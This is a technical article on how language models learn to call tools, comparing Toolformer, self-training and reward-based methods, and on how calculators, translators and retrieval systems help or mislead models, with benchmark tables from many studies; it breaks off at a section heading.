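Toolformer started as GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters. Schick and colleagues also tested the finished model with its calls disabled, a comparison missing for LaMDA. GPT-3 is the original version, about 25 times the size of GPT-J. The numbers below are percentages of correct answers.

| Test (tool that Toolformer mainly used) | GPT-J | Toolformer, calls disabled | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
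|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD facts (question answering) | 17.8 | 22.1 | 33.8 | 26.8 |
| Google-RE facts (question answering) | 4.9 | 6.3 | 11.5 | 7.0 |
| T-REx facts (question answering) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| ASDiv sums (calculator) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| SVAMP sums (calculator) | 5.2 | 6.3 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
| MAWPS sums (calculator) | 9.9 | 15.0 | 44.0 | 19.8 |
| Web Questions (Wikipedia search) | 18.5 | 18.9 | 26.3 | 29.0 |
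| Natural Questions (Wikipedia search) | 12.8 | 12.6 | 17.7 | 22.6 |
| TriviaQA (Wikipedia search) | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |
| MLQA, Spanish (translator) | 15.2 | 19.8 | 20.6 | 3.4 |
| MLQA, German (translator) | 16.5 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 1.1 |
| MLQA, Hindi (translator, rarely) | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| MLQA, Vietnamese (translator) | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.6 | 1.7 |
| MLQA, Chinese (translator) | 18.2 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 17.7 |
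| MLQA, Arabic (translator) | 8.2 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| Dateset, date questions (calendar) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
| TempLAMA, changing facts (search and question answering) | 13.7 | 12.7 | 16.3 | 15.5 |

The calculator made the biggest difference. Training on calls improved arithmetic even when Toolformer couldn't make any, perhaps because the model had seen many worked sums. Using the calculator added another 25.6 points on ASDiv. Wikipedia search helped less, and Toolformer still scored below GPT-3 with it. Schick and colleagues blame the simple search engine, which often returned poor matches, and the model's inability to rephrase a query or look further down the results.

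The translator added at most 1.8 points in any language. In MLQA, the question is in a foreign language and the passage with the answer is in English. GPT-J got between 23% and 27% right when both were in English, so the translator recovered little of the accuracy lost to the language barrier. For German, Chinese and Arabic, Toolformer did worse than the original GPT-J, because the additional training on web pages had weakened its ability in these languages. In Hindi, Toolformer called the translator on only 7.3% of questions, compared with 63.8% to 94.9% in the other languages.

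Toolformer was also limited to one call per question, and its training pages contained no chains of calls because the procedure generated each call independently. The best way to answer a TempLAMA question, such as which club a footballer currently plays for, would be to get today's date and then include it in a second call. Toolformer used the calendar on 0.2% of TempLAMA questions.

When the researchers applied the method to smaller models, most tools helped only those with at least around 775 million parameters. Wikipedia search, which seems to be easier to use, also helped models below that size. Parisi and colleagues' smallest model, with 220 million parameters, benefited from tools too, but it had to learn only one task with one tool.

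#### How a decoding setting changed the number of calls

The results above depend on a setting that Schick and colleagues chose, although they describe Toolformer as deciding for itself when to call a tool. Normally a model opens a call only if the token that opens one is the most likely next token. The researchers instead had Toolformer open a call whenever this token was among the 10 most likely.

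| k | T-REx: share with a call | T-REx: correct | Web Questions: share with a call | Web Questions: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no calls) | 0% | 34.9% | 0% | 18.9% |
| 1 (normal) | 40.3% | 47.8% | 8.5% | 19.3% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 52.9% | 99.3% | 26.3% |
| 10 | 98.1% | 53.5% | 100% | 26.3% |

At k = 1, the model was somewhat selective, tending to call a tool when it needed help. It got 44.3% right on the T-REx questions it chose to answer unaided, compared with 34.9% when it answered all of them without tools. But it called tools too rarely, and hardly at all on Web Questions. At k = 10, it got more answers right by calling a tool almost every time, but it was no longer selective.

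### Instructions without training

A model that follows instructions well may need no training on tool calls. Google's *Use external tools with chat*, a tutorial for an older chat interface, relies on a prompt alone. Its example problem involves 77 houses with 31 cats each, whose mittens and hats take a certain length of yarn. Without a calculator, the model found the right steps but multiplied incorrectly.

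The tutorial's prompt then includes an instruction to put each expression between two tags, stop, and wait for the result. The model wrote the tags correctly but didn't stop for the calculator's answer. It put 77 * 31 between them, continued with "= 2377 cats" (the product is 2,387), and went on to a wrong total.

A few lines of ordinary software solved the problem by deleting everything after the closing tag and then running the usual call loop. A stop signal at that tag would have kept the model from writing the unwanted text. With the loop in place, the model reached the correct answer of 5,499,648 metres in all five runs. It also wrote "Correct" after nearly every result, despite an instruction in the prompt not to keep saying so.

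*Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations* tested prompting on larger sets of questions, which give stronger evidence than one problem repeated five times, and the results were less encouraging. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 66.9% on GSM8K when it reasoned without tools and 64.2% when the prompt offered them. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, its score fell from 77.9% to 75.8%. The 70-billion-parameter version did better on GSM8K with tools (75.1%, against 66.0% at best without them) but lost 11 points on TriviaQA. These models could write calls from instructions alone, but the calls did not reliably improve their answers.

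### Training on the model's own attempts

The same 2025 study then trained the 8-billion-parameter model on those of its own attempts that reached a correct final answer. This is close to one round of Parisi and colleagues' method, except that it starts from a prompt and needs no demonstrations.

When the model was trained only on correct attempts that used a tool, it learned to call tools almost everywhere. The share of GSM8K questions with a call rose from 7.2% to 75.2%, and accuracy fell from 64.2% to 48.6%. Adding correct attempts without a tool brought accuracy back to 64.6% and reduced the share of calls to 5.1%. The clearest gain was on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, where the model trained on the mixture scored 35.3% on the final test, compared with 31.6% for the untrained model without tools. A search probably helps a model most when the answer was rare in its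 training data.

#### Rewards for the right answer

A model can also learn to use tools through reinforcement learning. It makes many attempts at a task, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded attempts more likely. Parisi and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that self-play is a special case of this, with a reward of 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for any other. By 2025 reinforcement learning had become a common way to train tool use. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) gives the usual reason: a model that only imitates examples sticks to their patterns and often fails to adapt to the difficulty of the task. The paper lists methods such as ReTool, which lets a model run code several times during one solution, and ToRL, which lets it explore freely when to run code.

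Rewarding correct answers tends to increase the number of calls. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), a model trained on examples made fewer than one working call per attempt at an arithmetic puzzle. Reinforcement learning raised this to about one, and accuracy rose too. But the number can keep growing after the calls have stopped helping, because the reward doesn't penalize unnecessary calls. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), Zeng, You and colleagues saw the number of turns with a call grow by 65% during such training. When they also rewarded efficiency, calls fell by 66.7% in a model with 7 billion parameters and by 60.7% in one with 32 billion, with no loss of accuracy.

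Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to call a tool in response to the wrong cues. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes training tasks in which an irrelevant feature of the prompt usually appeared together with the need for a certain tool. The trained models then called the tool when they saw the feature, even if the task didn't require it, and the rate of these unnecessary calls rose by up to 39%. This happened only after a model had learned to use the tool reliably. A reward that accounted for whether the tool was necessary largely prevented it.

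#### Rewards for the right call

Other rewards are based on the call itself. According to *MATCH* (2026), recent methods differ in how finely they grade it. Tool-N1 gives the call full credit or none, while ToolRL gives separate credit for the tool name, argument names and argument values.

*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses graded rewards of this kind and needs no dataset. It makes two copies of one language model, called the Generator and the Solver. The Generator invents a user's request, a list of tools with descriptions, and the correct call. The Solver sees only the request and the list, and has to produce that call.

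Part of the Generator's reward depends on how difficult its tasks are for the Solver, which tries each one eight times. If the Solver succeeds in between a quarter and three quarters of the attempts, the Generator gets the full difficulty reward of 1. If the Solver succeeds seven times out of eight, the reward falls to about 0.58, and if it never succeeds the reward is 0, because the task may be impossible. After this stage the Generator produces 10,000 tasks, and software narrows them to 2,000 for training the Solver. The cycle runs three times.

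The Solver receives a reward for correct format and another for accuracy. For a single call, the accuracy score is

s = 0.2 · (tool name) + 0.3 · (argument names) + 0.5 · (argument values),

where each part lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the correct call asks a translator to put "hello" into French, and the Solver asks for German. The tool and the argument names are right and so is one value out of two, which gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.75. If the Solver also makes a call that isn't in the reference answer, the score is divided by 1.25 and drops to 0.6.

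The average score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on five tests of tool calling rose from 24.85% before training to 47.84% after. Training the same model on existing datasets of 4,000 to 210,000 examples gave scores between 43.60% and 46.06%. Acikgoz and colleagues don't report the variation between repeated runs, so the lead over the best dataset could be due to chance, but the 23-point gain from training is far too large for chance to explain. A model with 3 billion parameters gained only 4.5 points. The smaller model scored 6.2 points lower when the Generator didn't learn along with the Solver, and 17.4 points lower when both roles used one set of parameters.

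The tools in Tool-R0's training tasks exist only as descriptions, and neither reward depends on what a tool returns. The five tests also compare the model's calls with reference calls. The training and tests therefore cover only how the model writes a call, and how it uses the reply depends on its earlier training.

### What the training signal teaches about doubt

Suppose a model gets 85 out of 100 sums right unaided, and the calculator in its training is always right. If the model always copies the calculator's output, it earns the reward 100 times. If it uses its own answer whenever the two disagree, it earns the reward only 85 times, because it is wrong in all 15 disagreements. Training that rewards only correct answers will therefore make the model less and less likely to doubt the calculator.

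Cleaning the data has the same effect on models that learn from examples. When Kadlčík and colleagues converted their collections, they recalculated the marked sums and discarded examples where the results didn't match the answers in the data. This was sensible, since most mismatches in one collection came from errors in the original dataset. But the remaining training examples contain no calculator output that the rest of the solution contradicts.

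Toolformer's filter removes such cases. If the question-answering tool had returned 5,000 km for the Nile, the page's own figure of 6,853 would probably have become harder to predict, and the call would have failed the test. Calls that return nothing also fail. With an empty result, L⁺ equals the loss for the call without its result, which is one of the two options in L⁻, so the score cannot be above zero. The filter therefore leaves the model no examples of an empty reply, and few or no examples of a page correcting a false reply.

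Schick and colleagues also suggest an effect in the other direction. The filter lets some useless calls through, and they think this noise forces the model "to not always blindly follow the results of each call". This is plausible, because after an irrelevant result, such as a passage about a pop single, the page continues as if the result weren't there, and the model learns to do the same. However, they didn't test it, and the noise would mostly teach the model to ignore irrelevant results, rather than false ones that fit the question.

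Similarly, in self-play with a retrieval system, when a search returns a useless passage and the model answers correctly from memory, the attempt counts as a success and the model learns to disregard the passage. This requires a tool that sometimes fails and a model that knows the answer anyway, so a perfect calculator provides no such examples. The 2025 self-training study also tried training on pairs of answers, in which the better answer was always correct with tools and the worse one was wrong without them.

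Grading a model's calls doesn't teach it how to handle the replies, and a penalty for extra calls may discourage it from checking them. In Tool-R0, a Solver that makes one correct call and then a second to confirm the result loses a fifth of its accuracy score. The efficiency reward that Zeng and colleagues added can teach a model to rely on its own knowledge before calling a tool, which is a different skill from questioning the tool's reply.

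Training on deliberately faulty tools would sometimes reward a model for doubting a tool's output. This may not be an easy fix, since Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* that the additional training methods they tried did little to stop models from passing on wrong tool outputs.

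## What do calculators, translators and retrieval systems each add, and how does each go wrong?

Calculators, translators and retrieval systems improve a model's answers by very different amounts and go wrong in different ways, although the training methods described so far treat all tools much alike, since the model always writes text and reads text back. In 2023, Toolformer gained a great deal from its calculator and very little from its translator. Models can now do more unaided, which has changed how much each tool helps.

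### Calculators

An expression entered into a calculator has only one correct value, so anyone can check the output by entering the same expression into another calculator.

Occasionally the program itself is at fault. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of using Python to find the mean of 10¹⁴, 10⁻⁵ and −10¹⁴. The answer should be about 0.0000033, but Python returns 0 because it keeps only 15 to 17 significant digits, so adding 10⁻⁵ to 10¹⁴ leaves 10¹⁴ unchanged. Programs also differ in how they interpret an expression. On most calculators `2^3` is 8, but in Python `^` stands for a different operation and the result is 1.

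Usually, though, the calculator does exactly what the model wrote, and the mistake is in the expression. *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations* gives the example of a patient with a broken arm who pays $200 for a cast, $300 an hour for a 30-minute visit, $4 each for 30 painkillers and $6 an hour for two hours of parking. Without a calculator, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 wrote $200 + $45 + $120 + $12 = $477. The visit should have been $150, and the four amounts it wrote add up to $377. With a calculator, the model wrote `(30*300)/60 + 200 + (30*4) + (6*2)` and got the correct answer, 482. If it had put 45 into the expression for the visit, the calculator would have fixed the addition and returned 377, but the bill would still have been wrong.

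#### Long sums without a calculator

Language models have won medals in mathematics competitions and helped solve open research problems, but they still make mistakes in plain arithmetic. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to add pairs of random whole numbers with 1 to 100 digits each. All six became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already got a noticeable share of the sums wrong at 20 digits. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run short Python programs made only a few errors, which occurred when it didn't run a program or copied the program's answer incorrectly.

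Most of the unaided mistakes had simple explanations. Sometimes a model shifted one of the numbers by a few places before adding. At other times it mishandled a carry in a column whose digits add up to 9 or 10, where it is easy to carry a 1 by mistake or forget to. Bie and colleagues found that these carrying errors often behave like independent accidents. If a model fails at each such column with probability p, and a sum has n of them, the chance of a correct answer is

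(1 − p)ⁿ.

About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are of this kind, so a 75-digit sum has around 15. A model that fails at 5% of them would get the whole sum right about 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). A calculator doesn't make these errors, however long the sum is.

Multiplication is even harder. Kreitner and colleagues tested models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits and told them not to use tools. For models that could reason at length before answering, the researchers varied how much reasoning they allowed. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers.

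| Model and amount of reasoning | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication | Division | Tokens per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 76.6% | 14.2% | 6.6% | 21 |
| GPT-5, maximal | 98.4% | 97.8% | 91.4% | 8,749 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, minimal | 82.2% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, maximal | 91.0% | 42.2% | 48.0% | 11,901 |
| GPT OSS 120B, maximal | 89.4% | 87.2% | 45.4% | 1,820 |

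With maximal reasoning, GPT-5 has only 2.2 points left to gain on multiplication, but it writes almost 9,000 tokens for each problem. A call to a calculator with the same two numbers would take a few dozen. For a model like this, a calculator mainly saves time and money. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it would also more than double the number of correct products. (The researchers could not rule out that GPT-5 and Gemini used a hidden calculator despite the instructions, so their unaided scores may be too high.)

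Kreitner and colleagues regard both calculators and long reasoning as crutches. To use a calculator, a model must recognise each operation, write it out correctly and wait for the result. They instead encoded each number as a single token based on the binary format that computers use, and small models trained this way learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly. If large models use such an encoding, they may rarely need a calculator for ordinary sums.

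#### With and without a calculator

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison, using newly generated problems so that a model cannot have seen the answers. A calculator raised GPT-5's accuracy from 82.4% to 98.2% on multiplication, eliminating about nine in ten errors, and from 78.6% to 96.8% on division. Even on plain sums, accuracy rose from 91.2% to 99.4%.

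A calculator helped much less when the hard part was something other than arithmetic. GPT-5's accuracy at sorting a list stayed at about 87%. Its accuracy on Sudoku rose from 12.3% to 12.8% with a calculator, but to 67.2% when the model could run code. Solving a Sudoku puzzle takes a long search with many decisions, and no single expression evaluates to the solution.

Small models also have more trouble using the tools. Srivastava and colleagues found that GPT-5 interpreted tool outputs correctly 88.7% of the time, compared with 32.1% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. These figures also cover code and web search, so they probably overstate how hard it is to read a single number from a calculator. But they suggest that the models with the weakest arithmetic may not get the full benefit of a calculator.

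#### When a sum is too big

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, offer a rule of thumb for when unaided multiplication fails. They define the arithmetic load of a problem as

C = (total number of digits) × (number of digits that are not zero).

For 47 × 36, all four digits are non-zero, so C is 4 × 4 = 16. For two five-digit numbers without zeros, C is 10 × 10 = 100. Accuracy fell steeply as C grew and was often close to zero above 100. The models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, so the errors came from the calculation. GPT-5's results with maximal reasoning show that a model can exceed this limit by working through the steps at length.

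At the other end of the scale, a calculator adds very little. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, solved about 86% of a mixed set of easy and hard arithmetic problems correctly on all ten attempts without any tool.

Users may not notice when a model should have used a calculator, because its wrong answers look reasonable. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave small models almost 17,000 multiplications, up to three-digit by four-digit numbers. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by an average of only 1.1%. For 99 × 55 = 5,445, an error of that size would be about 60, too small for a rough estimate such as 100 × 55 = 5,500 to reveal. Checking whether the product should be odd or even would seldom help either, since about 90% of the wrong final digits were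 correctly odd or even.

### Translators

A translator is usually a neural network itself. *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, for example, used a small version of No Language Left Behind, an open model that covers 200 languages.

A sentence normally has several good translations, so translation errors are harder to define than calculator errors. "She left at once" and "She went away immediately" could both be right for the same French sentence, though they share only one word. Researchers often score a translation by how closely it resembles one that a person wrote, so a good translation can score poorly because its wording differs, and a missing "not" can barely lower the score.

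The translator also receives only the string that the model sends. Suppose a user is chatting in Spanish about Marta, who makes garden furniture, and writes `Su banco es muy viejo`. The word "su" can mean his, her, its, your or their, and "banco" can mean a bank or a bench, so the sentence has ten possible readings on its own. In this conversation it almost certainly means "Her bench is very old". But a translator given only those five words could well return "Your bank is very old", which is an acceptable translation of the string but not what the user meant.

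The model could reduce the problem by sending the previous sentence too, so that the translator's input mentions Marta and her furniture. If the model can read Spanish, it is easier to skip the translator and use the whole conversation to work out what "su banco" means. Translating first therefore has a drawback even when the translator is excellent, and whether it is worthwhile depends mostly on how well the model reads the language.

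#### Common languages and rare ones

In 2023 a separate translator could help a language model even with high-resource languages, which have a lot of text for training models. *GEAR* compared GPT-J with and without access to tools, and found that the tools raised its score for translating French from 22.7 to 38.4 and for German from 19.3 to 32.9. The tools brought no improvement for Arabic, Japanese or Korean.

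Since then, language models have become good translators of high-resource languages. *M-GATE* (2026) measured how well they translated the same sentences into 29 languages, on a scale where 1 is best. The average score was 0.89 for Portuguese, 0.88 for German and 0.87 for French, but only 0.31 for Guarani, 0.30 for Quechua and 0.29 for Fijian. Languages with more text in Common Crawl, a collection of web pages, tended to score higher (the correlation between the scores and the logarithm of each language's share was 0.86). According to *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026), weakness in low-resource languages is one reason language models were slow to replace dedicated translation systems.

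A model that translates well might still answer questions better in English. *No One Fits All* (2026) compared translating a question first with letting the model read the original, using translated versions of a broad test of school and university knowledge. Translating first worked better for low-resource languages but made little difference for high-resource ones.

The questions that gained most from translation also had the worst translations, because a translator has little text to learn from in the same languages that the model reads badly. A poor translation can still be more useful than an original that the model can barely read. A developer therefore can't decide whether to translate a language from translation quality alone, because the model's ability to read the original matters at least as much.

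*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) gives a sense of how large the gains can be. A Llama model and a Qwen model judged claims in Romanian and Greek using the right evidence, then judged the same claims after machine translation into English. The table shows their accuracy.

| Language and model | Original | Translated into English | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
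| Romanian, Llama | 17.9% | 50.5% | 32.6 |
| Romanian, Qwen | 34.2% | 42.6% | 8.4 |
| Greek, Llama | 24.7% | 64.2% | 39.5 |
| Greek, Qwen | 46.8% | 51.1% | 4.2 |

In both languages, Qwen did better than Llama on the original text and gained much less from translation. The benefit depends on the model as well as the language, and it will probably shrink as models improve. Llama scored 80% on claims originally written in English, so translating from Romanian closed only about half of the gap between its Romanian and English scores. The researchers attribute part of the remaining gap to lost context and oversimplified wording in the translations.

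#### Does a separate translator still pay?

A translator probably adds little for a current model when the user writes in German, French or Spanish, and it may lose information from the conversation. Translating first is likely to help when the user writes in Quechua, but that doesn't by itself justify a separate program, since a language model can also translate the question into English before answering it.

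The main reason to use a separate translator is that the model understands some languages badly. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model which relies on its own translations is limited by its own grasp of the language. It cites evidence that failures of understanding are a major reason why models reason worse in some languages than in others. It proposes training a model to call an external translator only when the model's direct reading of a question is unreliable. This seems the right approach, provided that the translator handles the language better than the model does, but both may handle the rarest languages poorly.

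A translator may also help after the model has found an answer. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) examined what happens inside language models as they answer in various languages. The models often seemed to solve the task first and then translate the answer into the target language. For languages with little or moderate training text, they could find the right answer but fail to translate it. If so, it would help to let the model answer in English and have a better translator put the answer into Swahili, for example. The study covered only two models, though, and the researchers don't claim that the pattern holds for every task.

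### Retrieval systems

A retrieval system returns what other people wrote, so a right output must be both relevant to the query and true. A passage can be one without the other, and retrieval systems mostly select for relevance. If a user asks for a company's address, a page with its old address is highly relevant but wrong.

A search can fail because of the query, the ranking of the results or the documents. All three played a part in an example that Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) give in *Retrieved but Not Read*. They told GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of three OpenAI models in its series, that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Luna searched PayPal's own website for Chriss's name together with "CEO" and "leadership". It got 18 results, opened none of the pages and confirmed that Chriss was the CEO, citing an article on the site. The article was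 out of date, as Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

#### Writing the query

Luna's query contained the name it was supposed to check. Pages that mention Chriss as CEO closely match such a query, and most of them date from when he had the job. A query such as "PayPal CEO 2026" would not have assumed the answer.

Models often guess an answer and then search for support. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced where models got the key information in their queries during long searches. In more than half of the queries, it came from the model's own reasoning rather than from anything it had found. This is efficient when the guess is right, but when it is wrong, the model may keep looking in the wrong place. After a failed search, the models often just rephrased the query.

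Some models also write better queries than others. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) gave two small models the same search engine to answer French trivia questions. Llama-3.1-8B improved by 12 points and the newer Qwen3.5-9B by 32, even though Qwen started slightly lower. The researchers suggest that Qwen's later training in tool use helped it search well.

#### Ranking the results

A collection may contain thousands of documents that match a query to some extent, but a model will read only a few, so their order matters a great deal. BM25, a classic ranking method, scores a document by how often it contains the query's words, giving more weight to rare words and less to long documents. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before. With common settings, ten occurrences add only about twice as much as one.

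BM25 matches exact words, so a query for "doctor" can miss a page that uses only "physician". For the query "Alex Chriss CEO", it ranks pages that contain those words higher, whether or not the pages are still correct. Retrievers that compare vectors, as REALM did, can match synonyms, but they can also return outdated pages.

The ranked list often includes short snippets from each page, and models sometimes answer from these without opening a page. Luna did so in 53.6% of its searches on the live web. Walters and colleagues also gave seven model configurations the same saved search results for each question. When the models opened no page, 6.4% of their answers were out of date, compared with 1.3% when they opened a page and cited it. For questions about sport, the open models' rates were 20.2% and 2.1%.

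This doesn't prove that the snippets caused the errors, since models might open pages more often for some kinds of question than others, but a further test supports that explanation. Gemma 4 accepted the outdated version of 14 out of 50 claims about athletes when it had to find the right page in a list of results. It never did so when the researchers put the same page into its context.

#### Stale and missing documents

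A retrieval system can only return what is in its collection. The Wikipedia search in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, a 2025 study, used BM25 on an index from April 2021, so no query could find anything that happened after that. Live web search avoids this problem, but as the PayPal example shows, the web keeps old pages alongside new ones.

A search engine that lacks the right documents can leave a model worse off than having no search engine. *LiveBrowseComp* tested six models on difficult questions, first without tools and then with a search engine from which the researchers had removed every document that supported the right answer. Without tools, the models found the answer to an average of 26.1% of the questions in at least one of four attempts. With the search engine, this fell to 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5, the strongest model without tools, fell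 from 44.5% to 8.0%.

When their searches found nothing useful, the models often abandoned a correct first guess, whereas a sensible researcher would have gone back to it. This was probably because the search engine still returned plausible documents that led them to other answers. The test is deliberately harsh, since few real collections are missing every useful document. But a company's internal search engine, for example, may well contain nothing on a topic that the model knows from its training.

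#### How much does search add?

The gain from search varies far more than the gain from a calculator because it depends on what the model already knows. The table compares accuracy with and without search in the studies by Walters and colleagues, *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* and *LiveBrowseComp*. In the last three rows, a question counts as correctly answered if at least one of the model's four attempts is right.

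| Questions | Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that changed in 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 23.3% | 91.8% |
| French trivia | Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 79% |
| French trivia | Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 63% |
| Multi-step web puzzles (BrowseComp) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.4% | 69.8% |
| Multi-step web puzzles (BrowseComp) | MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 73.0% |
| Expert questions (HLE) | Seed 2.0 | 50.2% | 58.2% |

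The biggest gain was on facts that changed after the models' training, as one would expect. Luna scored 91.8% with the saved search results and slightly higher on the live web (93.5%). The 91.8% is a little high because it leaves out questions that the model declined to answer, and because the researchers added the right page to the saved results if the search engine had not ranked it in the top ten.

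Search added the least to questions that call for expert knowledge. On *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a test of such questions, unlimited web search improved the scores of five leading models by only 1.5 to 5.2 points. An expert question may require an argument that no single page contains, and a strong model can already supply many of the relevant facts without searching.

A fair test of search is hard to design. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) explains that a question requires search only if the answer is missing from the model's training data and present in the search results, and training data differ between models. The test therefore uses questions about obscure subjects and questions that combine several facts, since a model is less likely to have learned everything it needs to answer them.

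*LiveBrowseComp* is a stricter test, with 335 questions that all depend on little-known events from the 90 days before the researchers compiled it. Every model scored below 2% without tools. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort for both sets of questions. Much of the success on BrowseComp therefore seems to depend on models having a good idea of the answer before they search.

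Search can also raise a model's score on a mathematics test by finding the answers, without improving its mathematics. Srivastava and colleagues gave GPT-5 web access for the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and its score rose from 72.1% to 89.3%. On the hard problems in *BeyondBench*, which are newly generated and therefore not on the web, web access raised its score by at most 1.5 points.

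### The three tools side by side

Checking that a calculator evaluated an expression correctly takes a second, but checking that it was the right expression requires comparing it with the question.

| Tool | Same output for the same input? | Typical error | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Yes, with the same program | The model writes the wrong expression | Easy for the value, harder for the expression |
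| Translator | Usually, until its developers update it | A wrong guess at an ambiguous word or pronoun | Requires knowledge of both languages and of the conversation |
| Retrieval system | Often not, because documents and rankings change | The passage is outdated or beside the point | Relevance is easy to judge by reading; truth requires another source |

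## Does a model call a tool when it needs one?

A tool can improve an answer only if the model calls it, but each call takes time and adds text to the context, and a search engine may charge for each query. Most models also have to decide whether to call a tool before they have tried to answer, whereas LaMDA drafted a reply first and then looked things up.

### When is a call worth its cost?

A call is worth making if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than it costs. Zeng and colleagues derive a condition that amounts to

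P(correct with the tool) − P(correct unaided) > c,

where c is the extra cost of the call divided by the value of a correct answer.

Suppose a call costs 3 cents and a correct answer is worth a dollar, so c, the ratio of cost to value, is 0.03. On a short sum, a calculator raises the model's chance of a correct answer from 0.97 to 0.99. The gain of 0.02 is smaller than c, so the model should answer directly. On a long multiplication, the calculator raises the chance from 0.40 to 0.98. The gain of 0.58 is much larger than c, so the model should call the calculator. If a correct answer were worth 100 dollars, c would fall to 0.0003 and the model should use the calculator for both problems.

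Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, separate need from usefulness. A model needs help if its unaided answer isn't good enough, and a tool is useful if it makes the answer better. Need depends only on the model and the question, while usefulness also depends on what the tool returns. A model that is right 97% of the time can gain at most 3 percentage points, even from a perfect tool. A tool can also be useless to a model that badly needs help, for example if the model doesn't know a company's phone number and the search engine can't find it either.

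Wu and colleagues asked seven models whether they needed help with each question, and treated a tool call as a sign that the model expected the tool to be useful. To test whether the tool actually helped, they ran each question once without it and once with a forced call.

### Calculators: many unnecessary calls

One test was to multiply several numbers of up to four digits each. The last two columns show how often a model called the calculator when free to choose, and the lowest call rate that would have given the best possible score.

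| Model | Correct unaided | Correct with forced calls | Calls when free to choose | Calls that would have been enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 100% | 66% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90% | 100% | 61% | 10% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 78% | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| Qwen3-30B | 42% | 100% | 97% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 31% | 29% | 11% | 12% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

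For the first five models, the calculator fixed nearly every wrong answer and almost never turned a right one wrong. All five called it far more often than necessary, but the extra calls were partly justified. The last column relies on hindsight, since GPT-5.5 can't predict exactly which 1% of the problems it will get wrong. The calculator was also free and ran on the researchers' own machine, so c was close to zero. Always calling a paid search engine would be more wasteful.

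Llama 3.2 called the calculator every time and got almost everything wrong, including problems it had solved without the tool. The calculator gave other models the right answers, so Llama must have written the calls incorrectly or misused the results.

The calculator was less helpful on GSM-Hard, which replaces the small numbers in GSM8K's word problems with large ones. Forcing calls to it lowered the scores of six of the seven models, and Mistral's fell from 52% to 28%. Only GPT-5.5 improved, from 72% to 75%. Wu and colleagues limited each output to 512 tokens, which may have left too little room for both reasoning and calls, so other set-ups might show a larger benefit.

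### Web search: the right number of calls on the wrong questions

In the main web search test, models wrote a paragraph about each of 500 people, places, products and other things that users had mentioned to ChatGPT. Another model extracted the factual claims and checked them online. GPT-OSS-120B needed help with 350 of the 500. Searching clearly improved 44% of those answers, but it also made 32% of the 150 already good answers worse.

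One of these was about "Sky Blue". Without search, the model described the colour, and the checker confirmed every claim. The search returned pages about football clubs with that nickname, so the model wrote about Coventry City instead, and only 58% of its claims passed. The question was ambiguous, and the search results led the model to a reading that it handled less well.

GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 on this test without search, 0.86 with a search every time and 0.85 when it could choose. The best choice for each question would have given 0.94, with searches on 39% of them. GPT-5.5 searched on 32%, so it made nearly the right number of calls, but often on the wrong questions. (Part of the gap is luck, because picking the better of two answers afterwards raises the score even if the search made no real difference.)

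Forcing GPT-5.5 to search lowered its accuracy from 65% to 57% on 314 short factual questions, such as who performed at the 2024 Super Bowl halftime show. But Mistral never searched when it wrote its paragraphs and scored 0.70, and it would have scored 0.83 if it had searched every time.

### One model can call too much and too little

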